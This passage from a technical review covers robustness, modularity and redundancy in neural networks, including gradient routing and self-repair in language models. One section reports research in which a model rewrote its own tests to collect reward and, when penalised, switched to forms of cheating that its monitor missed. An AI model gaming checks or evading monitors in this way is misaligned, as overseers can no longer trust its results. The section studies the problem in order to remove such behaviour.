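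Whether the evolved skull is more robust depends on what should stay the same. If it is the exact pixels, a weight that opens the jaw does damage. If the picture only has to remain a recognisable skull, the evolved network is robust to many weight changes, and it is also evolvable, because some of those changes produce useful variants. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured robustness in the second sense. The study changed each non-zero weight in turn and used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. The highest scores in the comparison, which appear to belong to the evolved originals, were 63% of weights for the skull, 86% for the butterfly and 57% for the apple. Even in these networks, changing a single weight can often mean that the picture no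 longer shows the same object.

### Objections to the comparison

The copy might be more orderly than it looks in pictures of its individual neurons. Suppose one neuron computes s + n and another s − n, where s is a symmetrical pattern and n is a messy one. Both neurons look messy, but half their sum is s, so the layer contains the symmetrical pattern. The pictures of the copy's neurons may likewise show its features in the wrong basis.

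Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first redrew each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation. The copy looked slightly more orderly but remained far less orderly than the evolved network. They also repeated the weight changes along random directions, each shifting a whole column of a layer's weights. This is equivalent to changing one weight after a random change of basis. The evolved skull still varied in sensible ways, while the copy still broke up.

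Random directions could miss an orderly basis if such bases are rare, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try every basis. This gap matters little for robustness. Random noise in the weights has no preferred direction, so a network that breaks up along most random directions is fragile in any basis. The gap is a stronger objection to the claim that the copy contains no orderly structure at all.

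Copies built only from standard ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, had the same disorderly look, so the unusual mixture of functions does not explain it either.

A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only three images out of thousands, with a separate network for each. The skull image was also produced by the evolved network, so an orderly network for it was bound to exist, which isn't guaranteed for a photograph of a real skull. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Joost Huizinga and others that found orderly structure to be common on Picbreeder, but those images also came from human breeders. Do and colleagues raise the same concern. When they applied their own training method to other images, they also found some orderly structure, though less in scenes with varied backgrounds.

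It is also unclear which feature of Picbreeder produced the order. NEAT alone does not seem to be enough. In a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, described by Kumar and colleagues, NEAT evolved networks without human breeders, using Picbreeder images as fixed targets. These networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Their larger size may be a sign of fracture, but a large network is not necessarily fractured.

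Human taste may have mattered as much as the absence of a target. People tend to like symmetry, and an image left many descendants only if visitors kept finding its offspring interesting. This would favour networks whose altered copies still look good, much as an evolution strategy favours weights whose altered copies score well. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models as the breeders, which could help separate the two explanations. With the default settings, the models produced a less varied collection than people had and kept selecting the same few parents. But the researchers did not examine the internal structure of the resulting networks, so their results do not show whether human taste was needed.

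Do and colleagues found that the layout of a network matters too. They trained networks by gradient descent and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. The share of weights that they could change without making the picture unrecognisable was between 5% and 28%, depending on the image and the optimiser. In networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard pruning methods, the share was zero. For each image, the share peaked at a particular depth and was lower in shallower and deeper networks. Gradient descent can therefore find partly orderly solutions when the layout suits the image, although their shares are well below the best achieved. When a single network had to draw three images, this partial order disappeared. This result counts against the hope that more varied training data will make a network more orderly,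 but three unrelated pictures are a poor test of that. Many different skulls would be a better test because they share a structure.

### Rewarding regular structure directly

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, reported a way to get more regular structure without evolution. They add a second network, an autoencoder, which squeezes a list of numbers through a narrow bottleneck and tries to rebuild the list on the other side. It can do this well only if the lists follow a pattern. They call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO, and train the main network on the combined loss

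$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat r_k - r_k\rVert^2$$

Each r is a list of n activities from the main network, r̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and K is the number of lists. The main network has to do its task with activities that the autoencoder can compress, and λ sets the weight given to this requirement. λ starts at zero so that the main network can begin learning the task before the requirement takes effect.

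Two details stop the networks from lowering the loss too easily. The method rescales every list to a standard spread, because otherwise the main network could reduce the error just by shrinking its activities. The autoencoder also learns only from the activities it already reconstructs best, often the best 10%. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the messy ones, and the main network would be under less pressure to change.

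Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, using an autoencoder to compress the neurons' activities. One version compressed each neuron's whole picture from 65,536 numbers to two, and the other compressed a whole layer's activities at a single pixel to four numbers. In the successful runs, many more neurons were symmetrical than under ordinary gradient descent. But success depended on the random starting weights, and both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The autoencoder directly rewards regular patterns, so their presence does not show that the network has become better at anything.

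The second experiment tested for a practical benefit, using division modulo 97. Here x/y is the number z, from 0 to 96, for which z × y leaves the remainder x when divided by 97. For example, 3/2 is 50, because 50 × 2 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested on the rest.

A transformer in this setting memorises its training problems in under 1,000 steps but gets almost no unseen problems right until much later, when its accuracy on them rises quickly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, is the best-known way to speed it up. The table shows the median number of steps before the transformer solved 99% of the unseen problems, and how many of eight runs reached that level within the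 limit. "Attention" here means the weights that determine how much the transformer draws on each earlier symbol.

| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no autoencoder) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| Each neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | No median (1 of 8) |
| Each attention link across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
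| A layer's neurons, one problem at a time | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |
| A layer's attention, one problem at a time | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |

The best version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay the improvement was 114-fold, but two of the eight runs failed. These ratios count training steps, and each step takes more computation when an autoencoder is also being trained. They also depend on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues fixed the strength of weight decay at a value that made the transformer generalise after about 100,000 steps, and tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error.

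Part of the benefit comes from the bottleneck itself. An autoencoder with frozen random weights still cut the median time to generalise to 33,000 steps when it compressed a layer's attention, compared with 13,000 for the trained one. When the frozen autoencoder compressed each attention link across problems, seven of the eight runs failed to generalise in time. Learning what regular activity looks like therefore adds considerably to the benefit, at least on this task.

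These results weaken the case that open-ended evolution is needed to produce orderly networks. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that Picbreeder's indirect search path explained its orderly networks, but allowed that a modified form of gradient descent might produce them too. Sheppard and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, obtained more regular networks with a fixed target, a fixed layout and gradient descent throughout.

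Sheppard and colleagues have not shown that these networks are factored as well as regular. A network could draw a perfectly symmetrical butterfly using symmetrical neurons and still have no weight that changes the wings without changing the body. The autoencoder rewards compression, but Kumar and colleagues themselves warned that compression is not enough, because the most compact description of a skull might have no separate control for opening the jaw. The natural test would be to change the butterfly networks' weights one at a time, but Sheppard and colleagues judged the networks by their neuron pictures.

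### The evidence from language models

The argument that large models are also fractured relies partly on odd failures. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that a person had three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and asked how many things the person had. It answered correctly in all three trials. When the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 instead of nine every time. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4, its successor, did not make the mistake.

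In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. Replacing "I" with "you" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, and the model changed it to "are" although the instructions said to leave it alone. A simpler explanation is that a strong tendency to write grammatical sentences would be enough to cause this failure. Each test also had only three trials, and current models are much more capable.

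Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers need not mean better structure, since the copied skull looks perfect from the outside. That is fair, but it means that a model's successes cannot count against the hypothesis, even though its failures are taken as support. Stronger evidence has to come from inside the models, and so far it is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb rather than one general method. Sheppard and colleagues cite others that found smooth, regular structures for counting, colours and the days of the week. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarely covered ones in fragments, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

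Neither study measured the robustness of a large model. Kumar and colleagues changed weights only in networks that draw a single picture. Sheppard and colleagues measured how soon a small transformer solved unseen problems of a familiar kind, but did not test how noise in its weights, lost parts or further training affected it once trained. Orderly structure might make some kinds of damage worse. If one mechanism produces the skull's symmetry, removing it could spoil both halves, whereas a fractured network might lose only one. Separate controls would make a model easier to correct, because developers could change one behaviour without disturbing the rest, but they could also help someone else remove a safeguard.

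## Producing separate modules inside a network

Ordinary training does not reliably give a network a separate part for each of its abilities. Researchers have tried to produce such parts by changing what an evolutionary algorithm selects for, how many connections a network may keep, or which weights each training example can change. They can fairly easily get a network that looks divided this way, but showing that its parts do separate jobs is much harder.

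### A score for wiring and a test for function

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. The usual score for a network's wiring, given some division into modules, is

$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the modules s, and L is the number of connections in the whole network. For each module, l is the number of connections with both ends inside it, and d is the number of connection ends inside it, so a connection within the module counts twice towards d and one that leaves it counts once. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module. The second is the share we would expect there if we cut every connection in half and rejoined the halves at random.

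For example, two triangles of neurons joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, three inside each triangle and one between them, so L = 7 and l = 3. Each triangle has seven connection ends, so d = 7. Each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, so Q ≈ 0.36. Treating all six neurons as one module gives a Q of 0. Splitting them into three pairs, with the two neurons that join the triangles as one pair, gives a Q of only 0.08. A program that measures modularity has to search for the division with the highest score. A search can find a fairly good division even in a random network, so the score means little unless it is compared with those of random networks of the same size.

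Q describes wiring, not function. Each triangle might compute half of the evidence for two different answers, and then losing either one would spoil both answers although Q is still 0.36. To measure function we have to remove a module and see what changes. Let a_j be the network's accuracy on ability j, and let a_j^(−i) be its accuracy on the same ability without module i. The damage is

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_j - a_j^{(-i)}$$

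A module i that is supposed to hold ability i passes this ablation test if Δ_ii is large and Δ_ij is small for every other ability j. Removing an equally large part from elsewhere in the network helps check that the drop in ability i isn't simply due to the amount removed.

### How evolution produces modules

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005 that evolving networks under changing goals can make them modular. They evolved circuits that were built from simple logic gates and took four inputs, x, y, z and w. One goal was to report whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w, and the other replaced "and" with "or". Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in how the circuit combines them. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a module for each comparison and could adapt quickly after each switch. A fixed goal produced non-modular circuits,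 as did switching between goals with no shared subgoals.

In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that modules can evolve even when goals stay the same, if selection penalises connections. Their networks received input from a small artificial retina and had to report whether certain patterns appeared in both its left and right halves. Networks selected for accuracy with a penalty on connections became more modular than networks selected for accuracy alone, and adapted faster to new goals. The task suits this penalty well, because a network can process the two halves separately until the last step. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) cites the group's work as evidence that evolved development can mirror the structure of its environment.

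But natural selection cannot favour a structure because it will be useful later, so it is puzzling that evolved networks are good at meeting new goals. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, explain this with learning theory. A machine-learning model can do well on new examples if it learns the regularities they share with its training examples. If it instead memorises details peculiar to the training examples (overfitting), it does worse on new ones. Kouvaris and colleagues argue that evolution can succeed or fail in the same way, with past environments as the training examples.

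Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a network of genes that develops into an insect with four features, such as antennae and front wings, each with two useful forms. The target insects were eight combinations of these forms. During evolution, they selected for only three of the eight, one at a time. They then started development from random states to see which insects the evolved network tended to produce.

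The result depended on how often the environment changed. When it switched every two generations, the network always produced one compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and three new combinations, but it produced the new ones too rarely. The network did not produce the whole class at any switching rate.

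Next they kept the rate of switching moderate and subtracted a cost for connections from fitness:

$$f = b - \lambda c$$

Here b measures how closely the insect matches the current target, c is a penalty on the connections, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In one version, c was the average squared strength of the connections, which favours weak ones. This penalty pushes less on a connection as it gets weaker, so weak connections survive. In the other version, c was the average absolute strength, which pushes equally on strong and weak connections and removes many of them.

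Favouring weak connections helped a little, and so did adding random noise to the targets. Favouring few connections led the network to produce all eight insects, including one it could not produce under any other condition. This is probably because traits within a feature go together in every environment, whereas connections between features reflect coincidences among the three targets. Penalising connections removes the weaker ones first, and these are mostly the ones that reflect coincidences.

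The penalty on connections has to be about right. The network generalised perfectly with λ at 0.22, but at 0.4 the penalty was so high that it learned nothing. Kouvaris and colleagues also built the targets from independent features, the case where sparse wiring should help most. If wings and antennae had to match, removing the links between them would do harm.

### Training with few connections

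Gradient descent can include a similar cost. The designer adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\lvert w_{ij}\rvert$$

where w is the weight between neurons i and j. To discourage long connections, the designer places the neurons on an imaginary sheet and sets c to the distance between them. To discourage connections between modules, the designer assigns each neuron to a module and sets c to 1 for connections that cross a boundary and 0 for the rest. Every update then pulls the penalised weights towards zero, and a weight survives only if it reduces the task loss enough to resist the pull. With λ = 0.01 and c = 5, for example, it has to reduce the task loss by at least 0.05 per unit of weight. The network loses some useful connections too, so a larger λ gives cleaner wiring and lower accuracy.

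Reducing interaction between parts of a network does not necessarily make them specialise in different tasks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Golechha and colleagues that penalised interaction between clusters of neurons. The part of the network needed for each task became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

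Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the idea of few connections much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code with nearly all weights at zero. After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

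The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, channels and connections, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. They used a program that switched off as many parts of the model as possible by fixing them at their average activity. For the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary (dense) models. One circuit in a sparse model decides whether a piece of text in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another identifies whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

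The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues switched off everything outside a circuit, and it did much worse when they switched off only the circuit. A circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary for its task. These results do not tell us whether other abilities survive the loss of the circuit, which is the other half of the ablation test. Circuits also have many links to the rest of the model. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses nine. In a circuit that tracks nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections.

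Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) found that the circuits the program picks out can misrepresent what the model does, though sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names in the examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the extracted circuits got nearly all such sentences wrong. Drori also found a circuit of about 30 parts that did well on a nonsense task, completing sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Drori blames the extraction method and does not think these results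 count against sparse training itself.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides independent evidence that sparse training helps. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have a meaning that can be put into words, a far larger fraction than in dense models. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

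### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Many large language models already have parts that look like modules. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each fragment of text. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where E is an expert's output for input x and g is the weight the router gives it. Two models in Jin, Ma and colleagues' *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) have 256 of these experts per layer and use eight at a time, along with one that is always on. This saves a great deal of computation, although the computer still has to store all the experts. But training rewards the router for reducing the loss, and nothing makes it send biology to one expert and law to another. Roland and colleagues note that routers trained this way do not separate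 subjects reliably.

A designer can instead assign one expert to each subject, as in an earlier method called DEMix. Each expert then has to learn basic language for itself, which works badly for subjects with little text. The method also needs complete labels, because any unlabelled text about a subject trains the wrong expert.

Gradient routing deals with both problems. It lets most of the network process every example but controls which weights learn from it. In a simple form, a weight w in region r changes by

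$$\Delta w = -\eta\, m_r(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial w}$$

where η is the learning rate, ℓ is the loss on example x, and m is a mask chosen by the designer. A mask of 1 gives ordinary gradient descent, and a mask of 0 stops that region from learning from the example. To confine virology to one region, the designer sets m to 0 everywhere else whenever the text is about virology. After training, deleting the region should delete the virology.

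Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They first trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder given the last 16 could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

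Cloud and colleagues also found that a region can attract related knowledge that nobody has labelled. They trained a language model in which the word "California" could affect only one channel in the middle layers, and the same channel became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a region has learned something useful for a subject, it reduces the error on unlabelled text about that subject, so the other regions have less to learn from that text.

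Their largest model, with 0.7 billion weights, failed the ablation test at first. They had confined 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples, after which the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The deleted neurons therefore held some knowledge specific to virology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them for ordinary text.

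Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence by switching the region off whenever the model trained on text labelled as general. They used the method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model performed worse on biology than one trained without the biology articles, when the two performed equally well on other subjects, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The method needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

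In another test, they removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million fragments, unlabelled. After the removal, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 fragments of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

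Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several modules at once, in models with up to 5 billion weights. Each layer has a large core that is always on and a small module for each restricted subject. Text about a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, and sometimes the core too. During some of the training on general text, the program switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

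Each performance score is the fraction of its training at which an ordinary model reaches the same loss. On children's stories divided by topic, the model with its alien-encounter module on scored 0.99 on such stories, almost as well as a fully trained model. On a topic whose module was off, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. General performance was 0.94, slightly below the 0.96 of models trained on filtered data. By this standard the modules pass the ablation test. The 0.61 is still well above zero because much of what a model needs for one topic is ordinary language, which it keeps when the module is off.

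The result also held for more realistic subjects. A model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and developers could switch on any combination of the four, which gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. When half of the training data had no labels, the model scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 when the labelled examples were filtered out instead. Training used no more computation than usual, and the modules added at most 10% to the active weights in the layers that contained them. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

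### Adding modules to a trained model

Most developers would rather not train a new model from scratch to get modules. Jin and colleagues start with a trained mixture-of-experts model and try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts that they can remove. In each layer, they find the eight experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for general text, copy them, and weaken the originals. They then train only the copies on hazardous text, and only the original experts on general text, with the copies switched off. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. Finally, they remove the copies and target any remaining hazardous knowledge with a conventional unlearning method, which scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text.

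The table shows accuracy in per cent with the new experts and after their removal, with all other weights unchanged. The hazardous knowledge test is multiple-choice, and guessing scores 25%.

| Model and subject | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 80.8 → 32.4 | 80.1 → 77.2 | 83.4 → 83.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 61.9 → 29.6 | 82.4 → 81.0 | 84.8 → 83.8 |
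| Gemma 4, biology | 71.0 → 33.6 | 72.6 → 68.7 | 69.1 → 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 46.5 → 28.2 | 81.4 → 80.7 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 52.8 → 26.3 | 84.4 → 84.1 | 84.0 → 83.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 38.9 → 29.4 | 72.5 → 71.9 | 63.1 → 53.6 |

Five of the six cases pass the ablation test reasonably well. In the biology cases, the general knowledge lost is mostly in neighbouring subjects such as medicine. The sixth case fails because removing Gemma's cybersecurity experts lowered its maths and cybersecurity scores by 9.5 points each. The failure was not permanent, since after further fine-tuning of the whole model, the same removal lowered the cybersecurity score by 11.1 points and the maths score by 2.2.

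However, the new experts did not hold all the hazardous knowledge. Before the clean-up, removing them from Intern-S2 reduced its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, which left nearly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge must also have been available elsewhere. The new experts did matter, since removing equally many of the original experts at random left the score at 78.9%. The low scores in the table depend on both the clean-up and the modules. The whole procedure also reduced Qwen's general knowledge score, from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% in the version without the biology experts.

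A module can also collect an unwanted behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to reward hacking. A model with 8 billion weights solved Countdown puzzles by writing code, and was rewarded if its answer passed a test. Because the test was also part of the model's output, the model could cheat by rewriting it. A monitor could recognise one way of cheating but not two others.

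When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that their monitor detected, the model switched to a kind that the monitor missed, and cheated about 26% of the time. In their own method, the monitor doesn't affect the reward. Instead, they added two sets of neurons to the model and let the answers flagged by the monitor train only one set, which they deleted after training. The model cheated in up to 38% of its answers before the deletion and hardly ever afterwards. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

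They also trained the model without routing, keeping the same two sets of neurons. When they deleted the same set, this model still cheated about 22% of the time. The wiring was equally well divided in both models, so the routing must have separated cheating from puzzle-solving.

The method needs a second kind of task on which the model cannot cheat, so that the neurons to be kept learn to work without the others. Ward and colleagues used programming problems. Developers may not always have a suitable task, and a hack that has nothing in common with the ones the monitor catches might not end up in the same neurons.

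### Containing damage, inspecting and removing

Damage to a module can stay confined to it if the rest of the network does not need that module. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned down one module's output, the model lost its ability in the corresponding subject, but its general performance stayed the same. Turning a module down does not test what happens when it sends wrong signals, which could do more harm than silence, as the altered cells did in cellular automata. Damage to the shared core would also affect every subject. Q cannot detect either problem, because it counts connections without regard to what passes through them. In the example of the two triangles, Q is 0.36 whether the connection between them carries nothing important or everything the second triangle needs.

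Separate modules help with inspection because engineers can study a small part and predict what the whole model will do. Gao and colleagues found that their bracket circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could also monitor a module while the model runs, and treat strong activity in it as a sign that the model is using a restricted ability. This would work only if the model cannot use the ability without the module, which developers can check with an ablation test but not with a wiring diagram.

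Removal is the most demanding use, because it fails if the rest of the network can do the module's job. The remaining parts may compensate for the loss, or relearn the ability with a little further training. Some abilities also overlap too much to separate, since much of the knowledge needed to help make a vaccine would also help someone make a weapon. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model that never learned a piece of dangerous information could still help a user who pastes it into the prompt.

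## Redundancy and shared causes of failure

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job. It helps a system survive damage, though it also makes an ability harder to remove from a network. Redundancy protects well against faults that strike parts one at a time, but not against a fault that the parts share. Programs written by different people share many faults, and so do language models from different developers.

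### Spares and substitutes

A boat with two identical engines keeps moving if one fails, but bad fuel stops both. A boat with sails and oars is harder to stop, because a crew without wind can still row. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses these boats to contrast identical spares with degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally made the case for degeneracy in 2001. According to *Multistability and metastability*, their evidence ranges from the genetic code to social communication, where people have countless ways to convey the same message.

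Degenerate parts rarely replace each other perfectly (rowing is slower than sailing in a good wind), but they are less likely than identical copies to fail for the same reason. The six-legged robot could recover from damage because its archived gaits used the legs differently. A thousand copies of its best gait would not have helped. Parts with different structures can still share a cause of failure, as sails and oars do when the boat sinks.

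### What a vote gains

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each errs 10% of the time, and the system gives the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them err is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

If three models each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. If the three models are identical copies, they always err together and the vote errs 10% of the time, so the second and third models do not reduce the error rate.

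Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that one time in five, all three models share a single draw: they are all right or all wrong together, with the usual 10% chance of error. The rest of the time they err independently. The vote then errs

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.028 = 0.0424$$

or about 4.2% of the time. Nearly half of these errors come from the shared draws, and adding models does nothing to reduce that half. With nine models the vote errs 2.1% of the time, and no number of models can bring it below 2%. The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is only 0.2.

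### Training for redundancy

The best-known way to train redundancy into a single network is dropout. At each training step, the program switches off every unit with some probability p and scales up the remaining units to keep the average signal the same. Suppose the next layer needs a signal of 1, and n units each supply an equal share of it. The expected squared error that dropout causes is

$$\frac{p}{n(1-p)}$$

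With p = 0.5, the error is 1 if one unit does the whole job and 0.1 if ten units share it. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by spreading each job over many units.

Random layer skipping, or stochastic depth, does the same with whole layers. It suits networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, because skipping a layer leaves the total unchanged. Later layers learn to work with whatever the earlier ones supply. Both methods prepare a network mainly for the kind of damage they imitate, as training on erased circles does for cellular automata. For example, switching off scattered units during training prepares a network poorly for losing a whole group at once.

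An ensemble consists of several networks whose answers the system averages or puts to a vote. Designers try to make the members err differently by varying their starting weights, training data or architecture. If k members have equally variable errors, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent members. Ten members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even an endless supply of them would be worth only two.

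### Self-repair in language models

Language models can partly compensate for lost parts even without being trained to. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns this total into a score for each possible next fragment of text. Researchers can therefore measure a part's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score. Its total effect is how much that score changes when they remove the part and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

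McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a part of a model usually did less damage than the part's direct effect suggested, even though the loss could also disrupt later layers. They had a model with 7 billion weights complete 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier text, they replaced its output with its output on a different prompt. When they removed the attention layer in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more. In the middle of the network, such changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, but on average they never restored all of it.

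Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, several of which make up an attention layer. They used ordinary text and models from several families, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. In some cases the model overcorrected, and the right word scored higher without the head.

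Part of this self-repair happens without any other part of the model taking over the removed head's job. Before the last step, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier layers. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

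Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, that each layer refines a running guess and a later head does a job if no earlier part of the model has done it. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has heads that copy names and backup heads that do so when the usual ones are missing. When the researchers gave the backup heads the input that the usual heads receive, the backups started copying names. The running-guess explanation is the closest of the three to degeneracy. However, some heads with very basic jobs seem to have no backup.

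Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair is the release of an opposing force that was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of just removing the core's signal, they set it to different strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the reverse signal. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

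$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a = 0.5 and γ = −1. In the intact model the component contributes −0.5, which counts against the right verdict. Without the core's signal it contributes +0.5. A researcher who compared only these two cases would think that a backup had switched on, although the component responds to the signal in the same way in both.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the core's signal. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal, like this one, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and only components whose weights visibly favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not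 apply elsewhere.

Such opposition is common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The stronger the earlier layer's contribution, the stronger the correction. In the models whose training they could follow, this pattern was absent early on and grew stronger as training continued.

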